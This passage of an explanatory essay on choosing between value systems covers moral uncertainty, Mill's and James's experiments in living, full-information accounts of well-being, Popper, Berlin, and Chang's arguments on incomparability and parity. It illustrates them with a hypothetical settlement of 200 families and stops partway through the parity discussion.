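# Choosing between value systems: ranking them in advance, hedging between them, and learning by trial

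## What it means to rank values in advance or to test them by living

A value system is a set of aims, duties and priorities that a person or community lives by, together with a way of settling conflicts among them. Most people grow into one without choosing it, but sometimes people have to choose, as when a country writes a constitution, a religious movement founds a colony, or a couple from two traditions decides how to raise a daughter. They have to choose before anyone can prove which system is best. Moral and political philosophers have looked for a standard that would rank the systems in advance. Those who doubt that they will find one have asked how to act sensibly without it, and some have argued that people should try out different values and see how their lives go.

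### A settlement of 200 families

Suppose 200 families are about to found a settlement and must agree on what to do with the income they earn there. Some want equal sharing, where all earnings go into a common fund and each household draws on it according to its size. Others want private earnings, with each household keeping what it makes and paying its own expenses. The rest favour a mixed arrangement, in which households keep most of their income but pay into a fund for schools, medicine and bad harvests.

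Each of these economic policies reflects a value system. The families who favour equal sharing put security and equality first, think that members owe one another support even when the work goes badly, and expect a general meeting to settle quarrels. Those who favour private earnings value independence, think that a good neighbour keeps promises and otherwise leaves people alone, and expect contracts to settle most conflicts. Supporters of the mixed arrangement give weight to both sets of values and will have to argue every year about how much each should get.

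Ranking the arrangements in advance means ordering them from better to worse before any of the families has lived under one. The families might reason from a principle, such as that justice requires equality, or from a forecast of how contented people would be. Judging after experience means living under an arrangement for some years and using what happened as evidence. The two overlap a little, because the families could read about earlier communes and so rely on other people's trials. In *On Liberty*, the classic defence of trying out different ways of life, John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to live as if experience had so far shown nothing about which way of life is preferable. He counted custom as evidence, but only presumptive evidence, because earlier people may have had too narrow an experience, misread it, or drawn conclusions that were right for them but don't suit one's own character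 and circumstances.

The idea takes its name from the phrase "experiments of living" in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), though later writers mostly say "experiments in living". In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James denied that anyone could make up an ethics in advance, and wanted people to judge social experiments by their results. The question of how to act while unsure about morality itself has a separate history. Catholic theologians argued over it in the seventeenth century, and philosophers returned to it late in the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, sustained discussion began with Ted Lockhart's 2000 book.

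### Two meanings of "there is no criterion"

One of the settlers will eventually object that there is no criterion for choosing among values. The settler may mean that no true ranking exists, either because there are no moral truths or because the arrangements are incomparable, meaning that neither of two options is better and yet they are not equally good. Or the settler may be making the more modest claim that one arrangement is better but nobody can tell which before living under it.

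In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association took the position that moral values hold only relative to a culture, and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's (Chris Gowans, *Moral Relativism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). People easily confuse these two claims, but someone could accept the second and still believe that some cultures do have better values.

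Walter Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes scepticism about moral truth from scepticism about moral knowledge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002). The first is the claim that no substantive moral belief is true. The second, in its dogmatic form, is the claim that nobody ever knows that any such belief is true. The first implies the second, since a person can only know what is true. The second does not imply the first, because some moral claims might be true even if we cannot find out which. A more cautious sceptic, modelled on the ancient Pyrrhonists, will not even assert that moral knowledge is impossible. The settler's objection is narrower than any of these positions, because someone can be quite certain that slavery is wrong and have no idea how to rank three decent ways of dividing an income.

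The families' next step depends on which of the two the objector means. If a ranking exists but is hidden from them, they can be mistaken about it, so it makes sense to collect evidence, keep the choice reversible and insure against having chosen badly. A trial could also teach them something if living under an arrangement reveals its worth, but that is a further assumption and not an obvious one.

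If no way of living is truly better than another, a community that tries out an arrangement can still learn how much grain it will have and who will leave. It cannot learn that it chose the worse arrangement, and it has no such mistake to insure against. It might as well take a vote, draw lots or go by what its members happen to like. Nor does it follow that the community ought to let every arrangement flourish, because "variety is better than uniformity" is itself a ranking of ways to live, and someone who denies that such rankings are true cannot consistently rely on it.

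### Views that seem to settle the matter

Several well-known positions in moral philosophy each clear up part of the dispute, but none of them answers the objector by itself.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), gives happiness, liberty and friendship as everyday candidates. A monist, who believes in a single ultimate value, might say that friendship matters only for the happiness it brings, while a pluralist thinks it matters in its own right. In the settlement, a pluralist could hold that equality and independence both matter, so families who correctly choose equal sharing still have reason to regret the independence they gave up. Mason warns against confusing pluralism with the idea that all value systems are equally true. Pluralists also disagree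 about whether having several basic values makes some options impossible to rank. James Griffin denies that it does, so a pluralist may believe that the three arrangements have a definite order.

Moral relativists hold that the truth or justification of a moral judgement depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On this view, "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but neither true nor false without qualification. Relativism is easy to confuse with the idea that a single standard can recommend different practices in different circumstances. For example, someone who cares only about good consequences might recommend equal sharing on poor land, where everyone needs help at harvest, but not in a trading port, where it might work badly. A relativist thinks that the standards themselves differ, but need not accept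 every standard that some society holds. David Wong, whose view Gowans discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for more than one true morality but thinks that human nature and the need for cooperation rule out many candidates.

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there are objective moral facts. Richard Joyce illustrates the difference with a diamond in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Anti-Realism*. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everybody could be wrong about that. Its $1000 value, however, depends on us, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of stealing is like the diamond being carbon, while some anti-realists think it is like the diamond's value and others deny that there are any moral facts.

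Joyce points out that anti-realism, so defined, leaves open what anyone can know. People can know the price of a diamond, for example, even though it depends on what people think. Realism does not guarantee knowledge either, since we could all be wrong about facts that do not depend on our thinking. A realist among the settlers might therefore think the right ranking is beyond anyone's reach, while an anti-realist might expect to work it out by asking the neighbours. James, for example, held that nothing is good or bad apart from minds that feel it to be so, but still insisted that "there is a truth to be ascertained".

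A person can be unsure about facts or about values. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, is treating a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which, so her uncertainty is factual. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but does not know whether she may have the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

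Alice's problem is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or good. The 200 families have both Jill's problem and Alice's. They don't know whether people will work as hard when they share everything, and even if they knew, they might disagree about what an idle neighbour deserves.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, here the claim that some moral view is correct. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral view. Some views express it as a number, and others only rank the options. One proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each view by the person's credence in that view, then add up the results.

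### The argument for plurality, taken apart

A popular line of thought runs: nobody knows which values are best, so live and let live. Spelled out, it makes three claims.

1. No standard ranks value systems beforehand.
2. So we should hedge between them, choosing something that will be tolerable whichever moral view is correct.
3. So many independent agents should try different ones, where "independent" means that their errors do not share a common cause, such as copying or a shared authority.

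These claims are better considered separately, because any one of them can be false while the others are true. The word "so" makes each claim seem to support the next.

Widespread moral disagreement does not by itself establish that no standard is available, though it gives that claim most of its appeal. Sinnott-Armstrong argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who disagree now might agree if they were better informed, more thoughtful and less partial, so a sceptic needs a separate argument that disputes on every issue would remain unresolved even then.

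Even if someone did produce a standard and ranked the three arrangements correctly, Mill would still have wanted people to choose for themselves among different ways of life. He thought that people exercise judgement, perception and even moral preference only when they make a choice, so someone who is steered along a good path misses part of what makes a life worth having. This is a reason for variety even when we know which way of life is best. It is a weaker reason for experiments, though, since people can choose freely without anybody learning from the result.

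Hedging also has opponents. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about the facts, not on their beliefs about morality. Harman argues that otherwise ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Hedden objects that any rule for hedging has to compare how much is at stake under different moral views, and he sees no way to do so.

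Many of their colleagues find the position hard to believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because people have to decide somehow and have only their uncertain beliefs to go on. That reply seems right about the settlers' predicament, but it doesn't solve Hedden's problem.

If hedging turned out to be a mistake, the case for many trials would be no weaker and might even be stronger. Jill sensibly chooses drug A, the one option she knows is not the best. Families who hedge will lean towards the mixed arrangement for a similar reason, because neither of the other camps ranks it first and neither finds it intolerable. If every new settlement along the coast reasons this way, all of them will end up with mixed arrangements, and nobody will discover how equal sharing or private earnings would have gone. Trials need some people to commit to a view that cautious people would give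 only part of the weight.

The claim that many agents should try different values is the one most often wrongly thought to follow directly from the others. The political theorist William Galston has argued that many goods have no common measure, and that people should therefore be free to live as they choose so long as they do not harm others in certain ways. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* replies that the lack of a common measure is no reason to tolerate diverse ways of life. If nobody can rank these goods, then nobody can rank liberty above solidarity or order, so a majority in the settlement that wants everyone in the common fund has broken no rule that the argument supplies.

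Relativism alone does not establish that people ought to be tolerant, because on a relativist view that claim may itself be true in some societies and false in others. Wong once tried to repair this with an extra principle, roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. When this principle is combined with relativism, a good deal of tolerance follows, because a society often has no justification that outsiders with different values would have reason to accept. However, the argument depends heavily on the extra principle, which is itself a moral claim.

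The 2011 version of Mason's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorted political positions on how much variety to allow by their strength. The strongest is that all the value systems in use in the world are equally true, and so presumably deserve toleration. A weaker one is that all of them should be tolerated, even if they are not equally true, and the most common is that only the reasonable ones should be. A government could adopt that last policy while believing that it knew the correct ranking. Mill wanted people to act on their opinions at their own risk, as long as they did not injure others. The adults in the 200 families can accept that risk for themselves, but their children will grow up in the experiment without having agreed to it.

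## Standards proposed for ranking value systems, and where each fails

If the 200 families could rank their three arrangements before building any houses, no child would have to grow up in an experiment. Philosophers have proposed many standards for such a ranking, and James listed the main ones in his 1891 essay. According to different theories, a thing is good if it strikes a mean between two extremes, is recognized by a special moral intuition, makes people happy, adds to their perfection or dignity, harms no one, follows from reason or universal law, accords with God's will, or helps the human species survive. James wrote that somebody had defended each of these as the essence of everything good, but that none had given general satisfaction.

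He could see why people kept looking for an essence shared by all good things. If there were one, the amount of it in each thing would determine that thing's rank, and philosophers would have to measure their own favourite ideals on the same scale as everyone else's.

### Pleasure, reason and survival

Happiness seemed to James the best measure overall. Almost everyone cares about it, and it comes in degrees. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can therefore in principle use a single quantity to compare a life of equal sharing with a life of trade. But people also do and want many things without aiming at happiness, and James thought the measure would fail unless it somehow covered those too. He also imagined a world in which millions are permanently happy on condition that one lost soul, far away, leads a life of lonely torture. He expected his readers to be tempted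 by this bargain and still find it hideous to accept.

If people are right to reject torturing someone even for a very large gain in happiness, then total happiness isn't all that matters. A hedonist can answer that our revulsion comes from ordinary life, where torture never produces so large a gain. That may be true, but the hedonist is then asking everyone else to give up a firm moral conviction, and needs some independent reason to trust total happiness as a measure more than that conviction.

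A standard derived from reason would have the advantage of binding anyone who can reason, whatever they enjoy. Under Kant's version, you may act on a principle only if you could will that everybody act on it. This rules out drawing on the common fund while hiding part of the harvest, because a settler who does so depends on the neighbours not doing the same. James objected that we approve of many acts only on condition that they remain exceptions, and that the best course is often cruel. The test also doesn't rank sharing equally against keeping what you earn. It rules out cheating under either arrangement, but the families could consistently will that everyone follow either one.

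Survival seems like a standard an observer could check, and a community that has died out cannot live by any values. James complained that it gives no definite answer where people most need one, and remarked that a Sioux philosopher would use it very differently than his own audience would. The settlers would first have to decide what ought to survive: the families themselves, their way of life, or the human species. James thought the will of God was too vague to apply as a standard and impossible to ascertain.

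### James's rule of satisfying demands

James concluded that good things have nothing in common except that somebody demands them. In his view, any claim that a person actually makes creates some obligation, and there are no obligations without such claims. It would be best to satisfy every demand at once, but some demands conflict. People cannot, for example, spend their money and also grow rich. James therefore thought the philosopher should try to satisfy as many demands as possible, and rank highest the ideals that people can realise with the least harm to other ideals.

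James did not think that anyone could work out which ideals those were by reasoning alone. He thought societies find out by trying things. Slavery and judicial torture, for example, gave way to the complaints they aroused. He gave existing customs the benefit of the doubt because they had come through a long experiment, but he also thought that some, such as private property and marriage, weigh on many people. He saw anarchists, free-traders, prohibitionists and their conservative opponents as taking part in further experiments, which he wanted people to judge by "how much more outcry or how much appeasement comes about". He expected a philosopher who made a bad mistake to learn of it soon from "the cries of the wounded".

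This sounds like a criterion, although James had just rejected everyone else's. Ruth Anna Putnam, in *William James and Moral Objectivity*, reads James as looking for a criterion that would judge moral judgements by how they work out in practice, and as believing he had found one. He also stated it before the experiments were over. He denied only that anyone can use it to rank the arrangements before trying them, so his position is less radical than his opening attack on ethics "made up in advance" suggests.

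The rule also leaves unclear whether to count demands or weigh them by strength. Suppose that 110 of the families mildly prefer private earnings, while the other 90 are terrified of a bad harvest and desperately want a common fund. If demands are counted, private earnings win. But James also wrote that a desire is imperative "to the extent of its amount", and if demands are weighed by strength, the common fund may win. Weighing them would require a way to compare one family's terror with another family's irritation, which James did not provide.

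William James's rule is to satisfy as many demands as possible, but it seems to conflict with his own example of a lost soul whose torture keeps millions of people happy. Millions demand happiness and only one demands an end to the torture, so the bargain seems acceptable under the rule, though James found it hideous. He could reply that everyone else's revulsion counts as a demand too. But then the bargain would become acceptable if the public were more callous, which is hard to believe.

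James's standard also depends on whose outcry counts. Putnam points out that on James's picture people have a moral life together only if they acknowledge one another as beings who make demands, and that racism and intense tribalism leave people unable to do so. If the free members of a slaveholding town listen only to each other, they will hear little outcry about slavery. Someone therefore has to decide who belongs to the moral community before counting the outcry, and that is one of the most bitter disagreements between value systems.

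### Judges who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill suggested comparing pleasures, and also what he called modes of existence, by asking people who had experienced both alternatives. *Judgments of Intrinsic Value in Mill's Utilitarianism* (Bifford, 1999) quotes the passage where he treats the verdict of those "qualified by knowledge of both" as final, or the majority's verdict if they disagree. The judges had to set aside any feeling that they were morally obliged to prefer one alternative. So the families might look for people who have both belonged to a commune and farmed independently.

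Bifford objects that an informed majority might prefer wine to poetry, and that people who know both poetry and philosophy might not produce a majority at all. More fundamentally, even if most experienced people desire something, it may not be more valuable in itself. Bifford still thinks it sensible to consult people who have wide experience and have shown integrity. This seems the right way to interpret Mill's proposal, with the judges' preferences treated as evidence of value rather than its source. That evidence is biased, however, because anyone who has lived both in a commune and on an independent farm has left at least one of them.

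Later philosophers replaced these experienced judges with an imaginary one who knows everything relevant. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) builds it up from the simplest theory, that whatever I desire is good for me. That theory fails when I desire a strong drug only because I don't know its long-term effects. Perhaps my good is instead what I would desire if I had full information about the drug. But I would also need to know about the alternatives, understand what I had learned and reason properly from it. To know how each life open to me would affect me, I would need to have experienced them all.

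The fully informed version of me may be so unlike me that their desires are of no use to me. Shemmer imagines a labourer without schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The labourer would hardly benefit from starting on a difficult theorem tomorrow. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give a more everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look.

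Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, offered a way round this by making the informed self an adviser. On this view, my good is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of me, contemplating my actual situation, would want me to want. The adviser needn't share my tastes or my ignorance, only take them into account. People can therefore be wrong about their own good without a stranger deciding it for them. The proposal also fits Railton's wider position, which *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) describes as the view that values of this kind depend on, or even reduce to, natural facts that are independent of anyone's opinion. There could then be a fact about which arrangement would be best for a particular settler, even if she never discovers it.

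That would not be enough to rank the arrangements for the settlement. The families would still have to combine the advice for several hundred people, some of whom will do better under one arrangement and some under another. But the main objections are to the assumption that an adviser could rank even one person's possible lives.

### Could anyone know what all the lives are like?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. For example, a settler named Hannah might have an adviser who has to compare a life under equal sharing with a life as an independent trader. The adviser could study all the statistics and everyone's diaries from both, but Sobel thinks this is not enough, because some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them. The adviser might know exactly what the members eat in the common dining hall,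 and who quarrels with whom, without knowing what it is like to have always belonged there.

The adviser could live both lives, one after the other, but living one life can make a person unable to experience the next without bias. If Hannah grew up with the common fund, she might never think of a sack of grain as hers. An adviser who joins the fund after forty years of trading will notice every sack that goes to the neighbours, and so will not learn what that life would be like for Hannah.

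The remaining possibility is that the adviser lives each life with amnesia about the earlier ones, then recovers all the memories at the end. According to crazy88, Sobel thinks this is the most plausible way for an adviser to get the necessary experience, but that it still fails. Suddenly remembering a life after many others have shaped the adviser's outlook may be very different from living it, so the adviser may misjudge that life. The process might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Hannah to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

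Sobel raises two more difficulties that do not depend on amnesia. First, an adviser who has known something close to perfection might see Hannah's ordinary life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. This conclusion would reflect how far her life falls short of the adviser's, not whether it is worth living. Second, Hannah's outlook will change with age, so the informed version of her at twenty and the informed version of her at sixty may give conflicting advice. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining their views would require a way to weigh them against each other.

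Connie Rosati argued the following year that no single person could appreciate all the lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her point with ice cream. Someone can try liquorice and then peach and say which they prefer, because eating liquorice does not change their tastes. A person choosing whether to become someone who feels for other people or someone who stubbornly fails to notice them can't compare the options this way, because they would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own left with which to prefer one. In Shemmer's blunter version of the core argument the two critics share, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time to compare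 such lives, and occupying one excludes the other. Shemmer thinks the argument works against Railton's view as it stands.

Rosati also doubted that we should listen to such an adviser, because what is good for me must connect with something I care about, and a fully informed self may care about other things. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it. Rosati thinks that Railton's kind of theory cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives already include ideals about what sort of person to become. This reply helps Hannah more if she has long admired the communards' generosity than if she has never thought about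 it.

### What defenders of the adviser can say

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests a weaker standard, in which "full information" means everything Hannah is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know, and he thinks Rosati might accept it. But if Hannah at her best-informed would know the commune well and the market town poorly after growing up in one place, and the reverse after growing up in the other, her two possible advisers could rank the lives differently, and nobody better informed could correct them.

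If the adviser's preferences define Hannah's good, the definition has to work in every case, whereas an adviser whose preferences are only evidence of her good can sometimes be wrong. crazy88 draws this distinction while examining a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an advanced AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The AI's designers could settle for a reasonably accurate answer. They might also replace the amnesiac with simulations of many versions of a person, who would vote and trade with one another. However, if Sobel is right that some lives must be experienced, none of these versions could compare all the lives either.

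Another possible solution is to ask the adviser only how good each life felt from the inside. This might be easier to answer, because the adviser would report on the lives without having to prefer one. But this makes felt satisfaction the standard again, and anyone who rejected James's bargain with the lost soul will reject that standard too.

A defender can also accept that well-informed versions of Hannah would disagree, and conclude that some lives are incomparable. The standard could still be a good one, just as a definition of "bald" can be good even if it leaves a few heads undecided. This seems to be the best answer to the complaint about too many voices, since it doesn't require the advisers to agree about everything. But it doesn't help the families much. They could tell without an adviser that any of their arrangements is better than starvation. They have to choose between several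 decent ways of life, and that is where the advisers are most likely to disagree.

### Each system wins by its own standard

Suppose someone solved all these problems and produced an adviser who knew every life from the inside. Shemmer asks what standard this adviser would use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, his wish shows what would suit John. In the same way, an adviser's wishes for Hannah might show only the adviser's own aims. If the adviser wants a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his uninformed self, we should suspect him of malice rather than infer that hard work is good for his uninformed self.

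Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was meant to explain. Shemmer instead proposes that advisers may recommend only what they could justify to the person concerned, or to somebody whom that person has reason to trust. This works well for a man about to drink petrol that he believes is gin, because he already wants to stay alive. It fails for someone who has only ever tasted chocolate ice cream and whose adviser has discovered that vanilla is wonderful, because none of her present aims gives her a reason to want vanilla. The restriction often fails for unfamiliar ways of life for the same reason.

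Nearly every attempt to rank value systems is partly circular, because people choose the standard using values they already hold. Families who care most about equality will measure the gap between the richest and poorest households, which ranks equal sharing first. Those who care most about independence will count the decisions a household can make without anyone's permission, which ranks private earnings first. Both groups can calculate honestly and still disagree. Bringing in an informed judge doesn't settle the matter, because they will also disagree about what the judge needs to know. A devout family will want someone who has spent years in prayer, while a family of traders may want someone who has had to pay employees.

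James thought that a philosopher needs an impartial test, but that any test has to rest on the demands of some actual person. Choosing that person seems to require relying on personal sympathies, so he proposed counting everybody's demands. That is fairer than counting one person's, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that some demands, such as the demand to own slaves, deserve no weight.

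The circularity objection gives less protection to a value system that fails by its own standard, because its supporters can't complain that the standard is biased against them. For example, a community devoted to equality is failing at equality if three eloquent families control its general meeting. An outsider can point this out without showing that equality is the right thing to care about.

### Popper on doing without a criterion

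Karl Popper thought the demand for a criterion was itself the mistake. He argued this in a 1962 addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which the online guide *Facts, Standards and Truth* explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls him a dedicated opponent of scepticism and relativism in both science and human affairs. He defined relativism as the claim that choosing between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because, even if there is, nobody can choose rationally between them. The second reason takes the settler's modest objection one step further, from "we cannot tell which is best" to "so it makes no difference how we choose".

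Popper rejected that step. Drawing on the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, he held that a statement can be true even though we have no general test for recognising true statements. In lines quoted in Brain Pickings' *In Search of a Better World* (2017), he insisted on separating truth from certainty and attacked the idea that truth is whatever society, the majority, or perhaps television accepts. Scientists can make progress without a criterion of truth, but they must be able to discover that a theory is wrong and replace it with one that avoids the error.

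Popper thought much the same about standards of conduct. Philosophers had looked for a moral authority in pleasure and pain, a moral sense or practical reason, but he denied that any such authority exists or that we need one. In his view, we learn our first standards by imitation, usually take them to be fixed, and later revise them when our actions and policies go wrong. Intuitions of right and wrong are in a way indispensable, but they often lead us badly astray. Even an absolute standard would be of little practical help, since our opponents could refuse to accept it. He wrote that "you cannot force anybody by arguments to take arguments seriously", and this applies to every kind of argument.

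Popper noticed a difference between facts and values that weakens the comparison between them. People do not create a fact by accepting a hypothesis, but they do create a standard by adopting a set of traffic rules, so it is unclear how they could be mistaken in adopting it. A country that drives on the left has made no mistake, although a country that let every driver choose a side would have. Popper would presumably reply that we can always ask whether a fact we are able to change meets our standards, that this is very different from asking whether we like it, and that our likes and dislikes can themselves be judged. This is true, but we judge them by other standards that we also created.

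How much of this matters depends on whether moral realists or anti-realists are right. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that people often express mind-independent truths when they talk about what is good or what they ought to do, and that they know many of these truths. If Williamson is right, Popper's argument carries over almost unchanged, and one arrangement can be better than another whether or not the families have a test for it. An anti-realist can also keep much of the argument, because people can find that their standards conflict, that a policy defeats its own purpose, or that they would never have adopted a rule had they foreseen its effects. They don't need a master standard to find these things, but they do need to share some standards already, or at least to hold several that can conflict.

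It is unclear whether criticism will improve values, as it has improved theories in physics, or only change them. Putnam defends James's comparison of ethics with physics by arguing that physics is less independent of us than people suppose, since scientists choose which theories to pursue partly on the basis of human interests and ideas of what is reasonable. On her account, science is objective because it rests on experience and because scientists stand ready to revise their theories and cooperate democratically. A commune could adopt the same habits. But physicists who disagree about a theory can usually agree on when a measurement counts against it. If half the commune's young people leave at eighteen, some families will see this as proof that equal sharing has failed, while others will be proud of having raised children who can manage on their own.

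## Values that cannot be fully compared, and what can still be ruled out

If equal sharing is either better or worse than private earnings, then one group of families is wrong about it, whatever we learn from the departures. Some philosophers think instead that certain good ways of life cannot be ranked against each other, so someone who knew every fact about both would still not find one better. If they are right, Hannah's ideal adviser would face a problem that more experience could not fix, because there would be nothing more to discover.

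### Berlin on goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, did the most to make this view well known. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he attacked the old belief that all good things must fit together in the end. He argued from ordinary experience that complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak at their mercy, so protecting the weak requires limiting liberty. Similarly, a judge cannot always be both strictly just and merciful. More money or better information would not remove these conflicts, because having one good in full excludes having the other in full. Berlin concluded that the idea of a society with every good in full is incoherent, and that people lose something of real value even when they choose well.

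Bourke's *The Politics of Incommensurability* (2011) finds four claims in Berlin's pluralism: goods differ in kind, they can conflict, some of them have no common measure, and they are in some sense objective. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. Justice and mercy may conflict in every trial, yet one of them may matter more in each. The regret people feel after choosing doesn't establish that the goods lack a common measure either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised 2025), James Griffin thinks people mistake irreplaceability for incomparability. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla can choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate.

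Bourke also thinks Berlin conflated a theory about the goods people weigh when choosing with a theory about whole societies. The families need to keep the two separate. Security and freedom may have no common measure, but one settlement could still be better than another as a whole, for example by having more of both.

### Having no common unit

Things can be ranked without a common unit, though people who say that nobody can put a price on fellowship often mean that nobody can rank it against anything else. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example from Greek mathematics. The Greeks had no irrational numbers, so they could not say exactly how much longer a square's diagonal is than its side, but they could see that it is longer. Ruth Chang makes the same point about well-being in *Hard Choices* (2017). No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and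 a lifetime achievement each add to a life, but the achievement clearly adds more.

Refusing to set a price can also be part of what makes something good. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and morality, imagined someone being offered a lot of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thought that people who would trade companionship for money have made themselves incapable of that kind of companionship, though their lives may go well in other ways. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, or that accepting the offer is irrational. Chang objects that, on this view, whether the two can be compared depends on which social conventions a person has joined. That seems right, but it may not be a problem for Raz's view, since joining a commune partly means agreeing not to put a price on certain things.

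### The small-improvement argument

The stronger claim that two options have no order at all needs a separate argument. Raz's example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) sets out the general form of the argument. Here, A is Hannah's life under equal sharing and B is her life under private earnings.

1. Neither A nor B is better for her.
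2. A+ is the same as A, except that the commune has a slightly better well. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to B.

If two lives were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. So if Hannah can add a better well to one life and still find neither better, the two lives were not equally good.

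The obvious objection is that one life may really be slightly better, and Hannah doesn't know enough to see it. Chang answers with an example. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. A sceptic can accept this and still say that nobody has the same authority over which way of life is better.

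Chang therefore gives a second version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. In this version, the income that the common fund pays Hannah rises one dollar at a time. If the income is low enough, equal sharing is worse for her than private earnings, and if it is high enough, equal sharing is better. But a single dollar surely cannot take a way of life from worse to better, so there must be some income at which equal sharing is neither. The two can't be exactly equal at that income either, because then fifty cents less would make equal sharing worse and fifty cents more would make it better, which means a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

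This version is harder to dismiss as ignorance, though it resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chang admits the resemblance, and Broome's alternative, discussed below, relies on it. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject the conclusion. They argued in 2023 that, of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other, because that is how comparative words work. If they are right, Hannah made a mistake in accepting either the first step or the third. Chang cites survey research suggesting that people do make such judgements, but this only shows that the mistake, if it is one, is common.

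### What to do when neither life is better

Raz concludes that the two lives are incomparable, and is not alarmed by this. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, quotes his view that a person normally has several options that reasons support, "with none of them supported to a higher degree than any of the others". Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work, gives the example of someone who gets a small pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. They can use reason to identify which options are eligible, and then they simply have to decide. On this view, Hannah may choose whichever life she wants.

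Chang thinks that Hannah's wants cannot settle the choice. If she already counted them when she compared the lives, she is now counting them twice. If she did not, bringing them in changes the question she started with. This is a good objection to the claim that wanting the commune gives Hannah a stronger reason to join it, but a weaker objection to the more modest claim that she would not be unreasonable to join either. Chang replies that "not worse" means little when Hannah's reasoning has produced no comparison of the options at all. In that case she can only plump for one, which Chang does not count as a rational choice.

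Chang herself thinks the lives are on a par, which is supposed to be a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Things on a par differ by some amount, but the difference favours neither. Chang argues for this with a chain of sculptors. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect, then another slightly worse again, and so on down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small improvement in a sculptor could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. If no step in the chain does, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

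Chang accepts that the argument has limits. Suppose that nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, and that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Then an outcome where you get 10 and I get 9 can't be compared with one where you get 9 and I get 10. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second outcome better, so here a small change does make the two comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, also objects that "comparable" is vague, so the chain may work no better than the argument that a heap remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

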